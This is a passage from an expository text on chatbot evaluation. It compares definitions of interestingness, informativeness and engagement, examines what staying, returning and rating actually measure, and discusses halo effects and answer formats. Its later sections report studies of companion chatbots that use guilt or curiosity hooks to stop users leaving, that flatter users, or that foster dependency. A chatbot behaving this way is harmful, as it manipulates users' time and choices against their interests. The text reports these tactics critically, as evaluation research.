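As their models improved, Thoppilan and colleagues found that sensibleness and specificity were not enough, and added a third label, "interestingness". They justify it with the example question "How do I throw a ball?" A chatbot could answer that you pick the ball up and then throw it, which is sensible and specific, but a more satisfying answer would describe how to hold the ball, swing the arm and let go.

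Their instructions tell crowd workers to mark a response as interesting if it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or if it is insightful, unexpected or witty. Workers who are unsure should say no. Five workers judge each response, and it counts as interesting only if at least three say yes and it has already been judged sensible and specific. The overall quality score is the average of the shares of responses judged sensible, specific and interesting. The example fits these instructions loosely, since the longer answer about the ball is more helpful but hardly witty or unexpected, and a worker could reasonably mark it as not interesting.

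Thoppilan and colleagues separately measure informativeness, the share of all responses that carry information about the outside world that known sources can support. A related measure, groundedness, divides the same number by only the responses that make claims about the outside world. If 40 of a chatbot's 100 responses make such claims and sources support 30 of them, its informativeness is 30% and its groundedness is 75%. A response like "That's a great idea" makes no such claim, so it lowers informativeness but doesn't affect groundedness. Neither measure requires the information to be new to anyone.

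The definitions come apart on quite ordinary replies to Maria's remark about the tarts. The answers below are what a judge would probably give.

| Reply | Specific (Meena) | New and relevant information (Yi and colleagues) | Informative (LaMDA) | Interesting (LaMDA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sounds fun!" | No | No | No | No |
| "Me too, I can never stop at one custard tart." | Yes | No | No | No |
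| "Custard tarts do have a lot of sugar in them." | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Portugal's hens must be exhausted." | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| "Monks in Belém made them to use up spare egg yolks." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions differ most on the joke about the hens. Yi and colleagues' definition excludes it because it contains no information, while LaMDA's instructions explicitly mention wit. A developer who used the first definition to improve a chatbot would probably get more facts and fewer jokes.

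LaMDA's definition also has a gap, since it excludes generic replies, even charming ones. Adiwardana and colleagues had volunteers talk to XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot optimised for long-term engagement. The volunteers reported that even its generic responses had a fun personality, but judges marked only 17% of its responses as specific. Under LaMDA's rules, none of the other 83% could have counted as interesting.

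Raters labeled LaMDA's responses "interesting" more often than they did crowd workers' replies, but the workers' writing was a weak standard for this criterion. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that the workers had little training and no financial incentive to write well, and that being very interesting is hard work.

### False, familiar and dull replies

A false statement can be more interesting than a true one. Thoppilan and colleagues report that when one of them asked LaMDA about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, its first draft said that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. That would surprise anyone who likes art, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, before Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. Under the rating instructions, a factually wrong response doesn't make sense and so can't be interesting, but this rule works only if the worker spots the error.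 The instructions for rating interest told workers to use their common sense, whereas a separate set, for checking facts, told them to look claims up. A worker who knew nothing about Gascoigne could easily have given the Miró claim full marks.

The same rule, read literally, would also fail a good joke. In one of Meena's conversations, the chatbot says that a cow went to Harvard to study "bovine sciences" and that horses go to "Hayvard". Both statements are false. Most judges would presumably recognise the joke, but would have to ignore part of the instructions to reward it. Checking truth as a separate criterion avoids both problems, and it needn't make a chatbot dull. After a search, LaMDA replaced the claim about Miró with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture.

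Whether a response is new depends on the listener. The story of the monks is new to Maria only if nobody told it to her at the bakery. A third-party judge can't know that, and LaMDA's workers had to assume that the speakers had no history beyond the few lines the workers were shown. They were predicting what would interest "someone", which probably meant people like themselves. Taking the majority label then hides disagreement. If a fact is new to two workers and familiar to three, it is labeled "not interesting", just like a fact that all five know.

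Researchers can keep the spread of answers instead. *A Matter of Interest* (2025), a study of maths problems rather than conversation, compares the distribution of people's judgements of interest with the distribution from language models. It draws on 63 people recruited online and 48 participants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The Olympiad participants may well find some problems routine that are novel to the online group.

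A dull reply can also lead to the best part of a conversation. Suppose the chatbot answers Maria's account of the queue with "What happened?", and she describes a wedding party that bought every tart in the bakery. The question contains no information and would fit almost any story, so it fails every definition in the table. A judge who sees only that response can't know what it led to. Someone rating the whole conversation can, but may not know whether to credit the chatbot or Maria.

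It may be better to ask about this skill directly. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition to build programs that predict users' ratings of whole conversations. Undergraduates talked to chatbots for about 15 turns and then filled in a survey. One of the ten criteria, curiosity, covers how much the chatbot tried to get to know the user, though none is called interest. Asking "What happened?" should help a chatbot's curiosity score.

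The organisers' language-model judge used a different definition of curiosity: whether the chatbot explored the topic further or encouraged deeper discussion. A chatbot that lectured Maria on the history of pastry could score well under that definition but badly under the students'. The model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the students' ratings. The different definitions may partly explain this, but this small model did poorly on most of the criteria.

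### The Alexa engagement evaluators

Participants can also rate their own interest directly. Venkatesh and colleagues define engagement as a measure of how interesting a conversation is. Since a conversation's length is an ambiguous sign of engagement, they recruited over 2,000 Alexa users as "engagement evaluators" to talk to the competing chatbots and rate how engaging the conversations were. Their ratings averaged 2.4 out of 5 across more than 10,000 conversations. Alexa users as a whole rated how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, and their average was about 3.

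The two sets of ratings still correlated at 0.90, or 0.93 according to the paper's table of results. This is possible because a correlation ignores the overall level of the ratings. If users give three chatbots 2.5, 3 and 3.5 stars and evaluators give them 1.9, 2.4 and 2.9, the evaluators' ratings are all 0.6 of a star lower, but the correlation is 1.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that people who explicitly examine a chatbot for engagement and interest judge it more severely than people who rate the whole experience. This is plausible, since a user may be happy to talk again to a chatbot that was friendly but only mildly interesting.

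But the two groups differed in more than the question. Ordinary users chatted because they felt like it, while the evaluators had agreed to do a job, and people who volunteer to evaluate chatbots may be more critical to begin with. Ratings varied with the choice of people even among ordinary users. Frequent users, who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice, averaged 2.8 on the same question where users in general averaged 3. The conversations may have differed too. Venkatesh and colleagues speculate that evaluators covered a wider range of subjects because they had been asked to engage with the chatbots, which could have exposed more of the chatbots' weaknesses.

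Amazon could have separated these explanations by asking ordinary users one of the two questions at random after each conversation. Without such a test, we can't tell how much of the 0.6 stars came from asking about engagement. The correlation is more informative, since it suggests that both groups would have ranked the chatbots similarly. But there were at most sixteen chatbots, and one that often failed to understand people would have done badly on either question.

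### How recent evaluations define interest

Language models now do much of this judging, and developers have to put the definition into the prompt. *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems* (2025) has a model score engagingness from 1 to 3. A generic, unremarkable response gets 1. A moderately interesting one, which might introduce an opinion or a thought, gets 2, and a highly interesting one, or one that presents an intriguing fact, gets 3. This keeps some of Yi and colleagues' preference for information, since the scale lists intriguing facts under 3 and opinions under 2.

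Other prompts leave more to the judge. One in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) defines engagingness only as whether the response is "interesting or dull". Its instructions give a scale of 1 to 5, but its answer form gives a scale of 1 to 3. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* has the judge score how well a response captures and holds a reader's attention. For this criterion too, it hides the user's request, so the judge can't tell whether the response merely repeats something the user has just mentioned.

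Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much the wording of the question matters. They asked five language models whether a response was interesting, yes or no, without defining the word, and then asked again in four other versions. Some of these added a near-synonym, such as "engaging", "captivating" or "compelling". After correction for chance, a model's answers to the different versions agreed at 0.39 on average. Agreement was 0.89 when the researchers repeated prompts unchanged.

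Subasic and colleagues treat the versions of the prompt as equivalent, and people who compared them mostly agreed. But "captivating" sets a higher bar than "interesting", so a model that rates a response as interesting but not captivating isn't necessarily inconsistent. This difference can't fully explain the low agreement, because agreement was even lower, at 0.31, for whether a response was understandable, where the alternatives included close synonyms such as "comprehensible".

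## Willingness to continue: the different things this question can measure

The last of the four Alexa Prize statements is "I want to continue the conversation." Yi and colleagues defined it for their judges as whether the user has an opening to continue, which is different from wanting to. A dull question such as "What happened?" gives the user an easy way to carry on, so it is enough to earn a "yes." The judges were also reading other people's conversations, so the "I" in the statement referred to someone who had not taken part.

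A judge who sees the statement without the definition will probably answer about their own wishes instead. Five of the ten peers who rated *SpeakEasy* gave it the top mark, but the meaning of that mark depends on how they read the statement. Other researchers ask about a future conversation, or measure how long people stay and whether they come back.

### One conversation, four answers

Suppose Maria asks the chatbot how hot the oven should be for custard tarts. It tells her to use the highest setting so that the tops blister. She thanks it and says she is going to bed. "Before you go," it replies, "there's one thing about Belém I never told you." Maria sends four more messages, mostly out of politeness, then rates the chatbot and doesn't open it again for a month.

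| Measure | What the researcher asks or observes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Is there a natural way to continue? | Yes, because the chatbot has just offered to tell her something |
| Wish to go on | Does Maria want to keep talking now? | No, she wants to sleep |
| Willingness to return | "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" | Four stars out of five, for the advice about the oven |
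| Behaviour | Does she stay, and does she come back? | She stays for four messages but doesn't come back that month |

All of these answers are correct, and a developer could present the evening as a success or a failure by choosing which one to report. In another version of the question, used in some pairwise comparisons, judges pick the speaker they would prefer for a long conversation.

Behaviour also needs an exact definition before anyone can count it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's work on AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, counts a user as continuing if they reply within ten minutes. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about sports data, measures return as the share of users who come back exactly seven days after their first visit, so visits on the sixth or eighth day don't count. This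 share rose to 2.39 times its earlier level after the system changed, but the comparison is between July and October, and the sporting calendar had also changed by then.

Different measures of how much people use a chatbot can also give conflicting results. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, counts active days, sessions, messages and minutes separately. It caps each session at 120 minutes because people may leave the app open without using it. A user who sends three messages every day would score high on active days but low on minutes.

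### Does staying show that people valued the conversation?

Behaviour is an attractive measure because people who stay give up some of their time, whereas ticking a box costs them almost nothing. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

1. People continue conversations that they value.
2. These people continued.
3. So they valued the conversation.

People might continue conversations they don't value, so the fact that they continued one doesn't show that they valued it. To draw that conclusion, a developer must assume that people continue only the conversations they value. A developer who also treats short conversations as bad must assume that people continue all the conversations they value. Judging the chatbot's quality this way also requires assuming that people valued the conversation itself and not, say, the fee for taking part.

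Users sometimes continue a conversation only to correct a misunderstanding. If the system mistakes Belém for Berlin, a user may need two more turns to put it right, and values neither of them. Venkatesh and colleagues, who used the number of turns and the duration as signs of engagement, recognised this problem. They looked at a random sample of Alexa Prize conversations and judged the effect negligible, but they don't give the sample size or a count of such turns, so the claim is hard to check.

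Their other results do support it, however. Chatbots with longer median conversations got higher user ratings (correlation 0.81). If misunderstandings had been the main reason for long conversations, the correlation should have been negative. Users could also leave whenever they liked, and they would probably have left a chatbot that kept mishearing them.

But that correlation compares chatbots, and users' ratings of individual conversations are much harder to predict. Venkatesh and colleagues trained a program to predict these ratings, using about 60,000 conversations. Its predictions correlated with the actual ratings at only 0.35, even though its inputs included the duration and number of turns as well as the words. Duration may therefore help to rank a dozen chatbots but still be a poor guide to whether a user enjoyed a particular conversation.

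Willingness to continue can be a poor measure of a chatbot that answers a question quickly and well. Someone with a simple question about an oven may be better served by a short conversation than a long one. Short conversations can also have lasting effects. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial, with a recruitment target of 220 adults, of a single session with a chatbot that helps people rethink a breakup. The session reduced their distress, and the main measurement came a week later. The control group had no conversation, so some of the benefit may have come from writing about the breakup. Counting return visits would not have measured the benefit, whatever its source.

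People may also stay out of politeness. Maria would find it harder to walk away from a chatbot if the student who built it were sitting beside her. In some studies, participants can't choose when to leave. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) paid 40 people 100 dollars each for a 90-minute session, including 10 to 20 minutes of chatting. The researchers enforced the limits on chatting time, so the length of the chats is little evidence of how long participants wanted to continue.

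Participants rated how likely they were to seek further conversations at about 3.1 out of 5 on average. They rated the chatbot higher on friendliness and informativeness (both about 4.2), factual accuracy (3.7) and engagingness (3.5). A person can find a chatbot friendly and accurate and still have no use for it. Behrooz and colleagues point out that people come to a research chatbot with little more than curiosity. A low score for continuing may mean only that they have satisfied that curiosity.

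Compulsive use is the clearest exception to "only", because people continue while wishing they could stop. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examines teenagers' posts about Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In 18.9% of the posts, the writers were frustrated with their own use, often because they couldn't stop. In 4.7%, they described quitting the app and then going back to it. A measure of return would count each relapse as a success. People who post about overuse are not typical users, so these percentages don't measure how common the problem is.

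### Lengths and ratings in the Alexa Prize

To win Amazon's grand prize, a chatbot had to hold conversations of at least 20 minutes and earn an average rating of 4.0 out of 5. Juraska, Bowden and colleagues (2021) report in *Athena 2.0* how close their chatbot, a finalist in the 2020–21 competition, came to meeting both requirements. The durations they report are presumably in minutes.

| | Average rating | Median duration |
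|---|---|---|
| Athena, semifinals | 3.62 | 2.46 |
| Athena, finals | 3.71 | 2.01 |
| All systems in the semifinals | 3.41 | 2.12 |

Athena's rating was close to what the prize required, but its median duration was only about a tenth of the requirement. Between the semifinals and the finals, the rating rose slightly while the duration fell. The two measures can move in opposite directions because someone can have a short chat and still be happy to have another.

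Ordinary users also had no reason to aim for 20 minutes. In the 2018 final, by contrast, the listening judges decided when to stop. Their decision measures fairly directly whether they wanted the conversation to continue, but not whether the person talking did.

Many users started a conversation by accident and left after one or two turns. Juraska and colleagues removed these conversations from their analysis, which is reasonable but affects the result. If five conversations last 0.2, 0.3, 2, 3 and 10 minutes, the median is 2 minutes, but without the first two it is 3. Some people who left at once may have disliked the chatbot's greeting.

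The ratings have a larger gap, because only about 20% of users left one. Suppose that 1,000 people talk to a chatbot and 200 of them rate it, with an average of 3.7. If the other 800 would have given it 2.7 on average, the average for everyone is:

(200 × 3.7 + 800 × 2.7) ÷ 1,000 = 2.9

If the users who left no rating would have given the chatbot 4.2, the average is 4.1 and it meets the prize condition. The 200 ratings can't show whether they would have. Athena collected about 38,000 rated conversations that year, but more ratings from the same fifth of users who are willing to rate don't reduce this bias. Comparisons between chatbots are safer, provided that the same sorts of people leave ratings for each.

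Return visits were also hard to interpret in this competition. Frequent users gave slightly lower ratings than users in general, so people who had come back were, if anything, a little less keen to come back again. But Amazon assigned the chatbots at random, so these people had chosen to return to the service, not to a particular chatbot.

Conversation length and ratings can rise together. Choosing topics to suit the user, rather than by general rules, seems to have raised both for the Athena team's chatbot. Among conversations of at least six turns, the personalised version earned an average rating of 4.02, against 3.85 for the other version, and its conversations were about 9% longer.

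Combining length and ratings into one score is riskier than keeping them separate. To rank topics by success, the team multiplied the number of utterances on a topic by the conversation's rating and summed the results. Ten utterances in a two-star conversation score 20 points, the same as four utterances in a five-star one. A topic could therefore score well because dissatisfied users spent longer on it.

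### When a high score is a warning

A developer can increase continued use without improving the conversation, most easily by ending every response with a question. In *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study about language models and mental health, one person complained that "every chat ends with a series of questions" and compared this to social media. This habit would be rated "yes" under Yi and colleagues' definition.

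A chatbot's question can also help the user. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 386 conversations that 110 people had with a GPT-4.1 chatbot over four weeks. The chatbot asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions. The researchers see this as a loss because they regard such questions as a check on harmful thinking. Hooks and helpful questions both keep the conversation open, so a judge needs to look at what a question does for the user.

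Maria's midnight conversation includes a tactic that real products use. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps, whose chatbots people use for friendship, romance or support. The researchers had GPT-4o chat briefly with each chatbot, then sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving. The sixth app, which focuses on well-being, never used these tactics.

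They then asked 1,161 people to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. When the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When it replied "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.6 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this hook made them more curious but didn't increase the enjoyment they expected from continuing, which they rated around 57 out of 100 with or without it.

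The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had stayed after a manipulative goodbye. About three quarters of these people said again that they wanted to leave, and 42.8% replied politely. Some were polite even to a companion that had described grabbing them by the arm. So politeness can prolong a conversation even when there is no experimenter to please.

Asking about future use would detect some of these tactics. When 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from an imaginary app, the arm-grabbing message raised their intention to stop using it to 74 out of 100, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. After the hook, it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply. A company that measured both how long people stayed and whether they intended to quit would therefore not detect a problem with the hook.

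Flattery raises people's stated willingness to return. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version took their side, and the other treated their behaviour as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated its responses 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher, but their willingness to repair the conflict was 10% lower. The study had no neutral version, so some of the preference may have been a dislike of criticism.

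In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order. When asked which one they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging one more often said it gave objective advice.

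The same researchers ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They spent no less time with other people, so the effect is modest, but it runs opposite to the preference for the flattering chatbot.

Liking a chatbot and wanting more of it can also diverge over time. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it act more or less eager to form a relationship. On engagingness, rated out of 100, the eager versions at first scored 11 points higher than the reserved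 ones, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth session. Over the same period, people's sadness at the end of conversations grew, and faster with the eager versions.

The researchers compared each person's trend in liking, or how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot, with their trend in wanting, measured by that sadness.

| | Wanting increased | Wanting did not increase |
|---|---|---|
| Liking increased | 45.2% | 13.8% |
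| Liking decreased | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency in the 23.0% of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This isn't a diagnosis, and ratings fluctuate enough that some people would fall into that group by chance. But a developer who measured only wanting couldn't have distinguished them from the 45.2% who also liked the chatbot more. Using the eager versions for a month had no discernible benefit for emotional or social health.

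In extreme cases, very long conversations accompany serious harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Conversations tended to run substantially longer after messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Because all 19 people reported harm, the logs can't show how often a long conversation is dangerous. They also can't show whether affection prolonged the conversations or grew out of them.

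These findings matter more once developers train chatbots on continued use. Nie and colleagues built a program to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes, and used it to help select responses for training. They interpret a reply as a sign of "engaging and satisfactory content". That is doubtful, because three quarters of the people who replied to a manipulative goodbye were still trying to leave. Preferences from trained annotators remained their main signal, partly because user behaviour was so noisy. In week-long tests with real users, seven of eight new models increased what the researchers call breadth of engagement, by up to 8.8%, and depth of engagement, by up to 19.4%.

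### When people return because it helps

Many people have good reasons to keep returning to a chatbot. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. The relief came from feeling heard. In another study, texting an AI companion every day helped less than texting a human peer, although the peers had first met briefly in person. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot significantly reduced symptoms in people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, compared with people on a waiting list.

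The same use can also have both benefits and drawbacks. In an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Kraut and Yang, 2026), people gave up AI assistants for two weeks. They became slightly less lonely than a control group, although 84.4% of participants had mostly used AI for productivity. Without it, they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to the assistant. Their earlier use may well have been worthwhile, as the argument from behaviour assumes, and still have left them with fewer conversations with other people.

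Usage records alone can't separate these effects. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that sustained use predicted slightly lower well-being, but people's circumstances may have affected both their use and their well-being. A comparison group makes the question easier to answer. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks with the companion Replika or with a game, to test whether the chatbot helped or harmed their relationships.

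Developers who have only one short conversation per judge can't run a trial like that, but they can ask whether the judge enjoyed the last few turns and had wanted to stop sooner. Maria would say she had wanted to stop four messages earlier and go to bed.

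## Whether the criteria are distinct, and how the answer format changes the scores

A developer might ask judges whether a chatbot's responses are comprehensible, on topic and interesting, and whether they want to continue the conversation. The four scores may overlap, because two criteria with different names can measure the same thing, and judges can answer several questions with one overall opinion. The scores also depend on the answer format. Two chatbots that score equally on a scale from 1 to 5 may look very different when judges have to choose between them.

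### Many names for a few qualities

Finch and Choi compared the definitions behind the 21 names they had collected and reduced the list to eight criteria: grammaticality, relevance, informativeness, emotional understanding, engagingness, consistency, proactivity (moving the conversation to new topics) and overall quality. They merged five other names into relevance, including "coherence", "logic" and "sensibleness". One paper had used "consistency" to mean that a reply was fluent and grammatical, which is unrelated to whether the chatbot contradicts itself.

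Papers often used different scales for criteria with the same name. Nine of them rated fluency, on scales of 0 to 2, 0 to 3, 1 to 5 or 1 to 10. A fluency score of 2 could therefore be the best possible mark or close to the worst.

Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, surveyed 105 papers from six conferences and found more than 27 criteria. They report that chatbot papers define both "engagingness" and "interestingness" as willingness to continue the dialogue. Under that definition, asking judges whether a response is interesting and whether they want to continue would measure the same thing twice. Yi and colleagues define the two differently, though judges may not distinguish them in practice.

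The two surveys keep different criteria. Liang and Li recommend five (readability, relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness) and leave out engagingness and interestingness because they think a worker can't judge either from a single response. Finch and Choi keep engagingness, but their list is meant for whole conversations as well as single responses.

The same question can also appear under two names. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, ask "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" and call the result engagingness. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) reuses the question and the name, while Smith and colleagues use the same words but call the result preference. A reader who compares papers by the names of their criteria would miss this match, and would wrongly equate these engagingness scores with others that come from asking people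 how much they enjoyed the chat.

### What the Alexa Prize answers imply

Comparing definitions can show which questions ought to overlap, but only the answers show whether judges treat them as separate. The Alexa Prize annotations are some evidence of this. The shares of "yes" answers, such as 71% for willingness to continue and 16% for interest, limit how far two sets of answers can have overlapped. If a share *a* of responses passes one question and a smaller share *b* passes another, then:

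share passing the first but not the second ≥ a − b

The share is smallest when every response that passes the second question also passes the first, and it grows as the two groups of "yes" answers overlap less.

| Combination of answers | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuable but not interesting | 55% | 71% |
| Interesting but not continuable | 0% | 16% |
| Comprehensible but off topic | 35% | 55% |
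| On topic but not comprehensible | 0% | 20% |

The questions about engagement may have given such different results because they measure different things, as their definitions suggest. Or they may measure much the same quality, with more of it needed to count as interesting.

The second row of the table would help to decide whether interest is just a stricter version of willingness to continue. If it is, hardly any responses would be interesting but not continuable. Yi and colleagues collected all four answers for each response but published only a separate share for each question, so this figure could be anywhere from 0% to 16%. They found that a program predicted the answers better when trained on all four questions together, and they suspect this is because the questions are closely related.

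A correlation between the two sets of answers wouldn't settle the matter by itself. For yes/no questions, where *c* is the share of responses that get a "yes" to both, it is:

correlation = (c − ab) ÷ √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If 71% of responses are rated continuable and 16% interesting, at most 16% can be both, so the correlation between the two ratings can't exceed 0.28. A correlation of 0.28 would mean that every interesting response was also continuable, but a developer might take it to mean that the two questions had little to do with each other. For "comprehensible" and "on topic", the limit is 0.45.

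### When one impression colours every answer

In the halo effect, a judge's general impression of a chatbot affects their answers to specific questions. Maria, for example, might like the story of the monks so much that she gives the chatbot top marks for everything, including the comprehensibility of a reply she had to read three times. The effect can also lower scores, as when one rude reply makes a chatbot seem dull and ungrammatical too. If the effect is strong enough, four questions measure only how much the judge liked the chatbot.

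The halo effect makes ratings of different criteria rise and fall together, so a high correlation between criteria that should be largely independent is a reason to suspect it. The correlation isn't proof, because a better chatbot may be better in every respect. One way to check is to have different people rate each criterion. Suppose comprehensibility and interest correlate at 0.7 when the same people rate both, but at 0.3 when one group rates comprehensibility and another rates interest. The conversations are the same, so the difference comes from the judges. Some of that difference may not be a halo effect, since a keen baker might find replies about baking both clearer and more interesting than other people do.

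Finch and Choi's study of 100 Alexa Prize conversations allows a rough version of this check. They chose 20 conversations for each star rating that users had given, and one of the two researchers rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on all eight criteria. This researcher's relevance ratings averaged 1.94 for the conversations he or she considered worst overall and 4.33 for those considered best. The difference was smaller when the conversations were grouped by the users' ratings, with average relevance of 2.20 for one-star conversations and 3.30 for five-star ones.

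A halo effect would produce this pattern, because one person supplied both ratings in the first comparison. But the researcher may have cared more about relevance than the users did. The researcher also gave the top overall mark to only three conversations. Any halo was limited, since grammaticality moved in the opposite direction, falling from 5.00 in the worst conversations to 4.33 in the best.

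Another approach is to alter one thing about a chatbot and see which ratings change. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) tested 28 versions of a chatbot with more than 100 crowd workers each. The workers and the chatbot played invented characters and chatted for six turns. The workers then answered eight questions, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. One version penalised repetition, and others also favoured rarer words to make the replies more specific. The table gives average ratings for three versions and for conversations with another person.

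| Criterion | Original chatbot | Less repetition | Less repetition and rarer words | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | 2.35 | 2.89 | 2.96 | 3.31 |
| Interestingness | 2.35 | 2.96 | 3.06 | 3.23 |
| Listening | 2.63 | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.64 |
| Fluency | 3.23 | 3.66 | 3.52 | 3.66 |
| Making sense | 3.40 | 3.68 | 3.50 | 3.84 |
| Humanness | 1.81 | 2.50 | 2.41 | 3.40 |

Reducing repetition improved every rating, even fluency, for which workers rated how naturally the chatbot spoke English. The most serious repetition was between one reply and the next, so many individual sentences may have been no more natural than before. See and colleagues conclude that repetition was the biggest weakness of such chatbots. Some of the improvement could also be a halo effect, in which workers who were less annoyed gave higher ratings on every criterion.

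However, the workers did distinguish between some of the six criteria. They thought the version with rarer words made less sense but was, if anything, more interesting. The less repetitive chatbot scored fairly close to a person on engagingness but almost a full point lower on humanness, so people can enjoy talking to something that they are fairly sure is a machine.

### Finer scales and what an average assumes

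Continuous scales give more consistent ratings than Likert items, but they may make it harder to tell criteria apart. *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* compares four answer formats, with 40 crowd workers using each one. The workers judged the readability and coherence of three chatbots' replies to the same 50 Reddit conversations. In the Likert format, they used a scale from 1 to 6. In two others, they could give any number from 0 to 999, using a person's reply as a reference. The reference value was 100 in one of these formats and calculated by a program in the other. In the last format, the workers ranked the replies from best to worst.

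| Format | Consistency of readability ratings | Correlation between readability and coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Likert scale, 1 to 6 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Any number, reference fixed at 100 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Any number, calculated reference | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ranking from best to worst | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The format with the most consistent ratings also had the highest correlation between the two criteria. The researchers suspect anchoring, in which people stay too close to a number they have just seen. A worker who thinks a reply is about half as good as the reference might write 50 for both readability and coherence. That would make the ratings more consistent without making either a better measure of its criterion. The Likert ratings may have a low correlation partly because they were noisier, so the true correlation could lie between the Likert result and the highest one. The experiment also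 can't separate the effect of a fine scale from the effect of a reference number, because each version had both or neither.

Averaging Likert answers creates a different problem. It treats all the steps as equal, so that moving from 1 to 2 means as much as moving from 4 to 5, but the labels only put the answers in order. Suppose four people rate chatbot A as 3, 3, 3 and 3, and chatbot B as 2, 2, 5 and 5. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. Now suppose that the step from "disagree" to "neutral" is twice as large as the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree", and that each of the top two steps is half as large as that first step. The five answers would then be worth 1, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5. With the same answers, A would average 4 and B still 3.5, so A would rank higher.

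For this reason, some methodologists treat Likert answers as ranks and prefer medians or counts to averages. Carifio (2008) objects that these methodologists confuse a single item with a scale made of several items. He compares items to atoms and scales to molecules, which have properties that their atoms lack. A total over many items may therefore have roughly equal steps even if no single item does.

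That defence is of little help to most chatbot developers, who ask one question per criterion. The students who built *SpeakEasy*, for instance, asked four questions, each meant to measure something different. They could have combined the four answers into a scale only if the questions all measured one underlying quality, and then there would be little reason to report the answers separately.

Averages can mislead even when the steps are equal. See and colleagues' question about inquisitiveness ran from "Didn't ask about me at all" (1) to "Asked about me too much" (4), which makes 3 the best answer. A chatbot that gets 2 from half its users and 4 from the other half averages 3, though none of them chose it. In their experiment, a version that asked a question in 99.5% of its replies averaged 2.94, closer to 3 than any other version. Only 11.9% of workers said that it asked too much, but it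 was less engaging than a version that asked questions in about two thirds of its replies. Reporting how many people chose each answer avoids both problems and takes only one more line.

### Choosing between two chatbots

See and colleagues found surprisingly little difference in interestingness ratings between versions of their chatbot. They then showed other workers pairs of the same conversations and asked which speaker was more interesting. One version with rarer words had scored 3.06 on the rating scale, against 2.96 for the version without them, but it won 84.1% of about 300 judgements in the direct comparison.

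Other things changed along with the format. The workers who gave ratings had taken part in the conversations, while those who made comparisons had only read them. The first group also rated how interesting the *conversation* was, while the second compared how interesting the *speakers* were. See and colleagues suspect that the first group may have been rating the task of chatting as an invented character, which can hold only limited interest whoever the partner is.

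Li and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general method. A judge sees two whole conversations side by side, with one speaker highlighted in each, and picks one of the highlighted speakers. When both highlighted speakers were the same chatbot, the choices were close to 50-50, as they should be.

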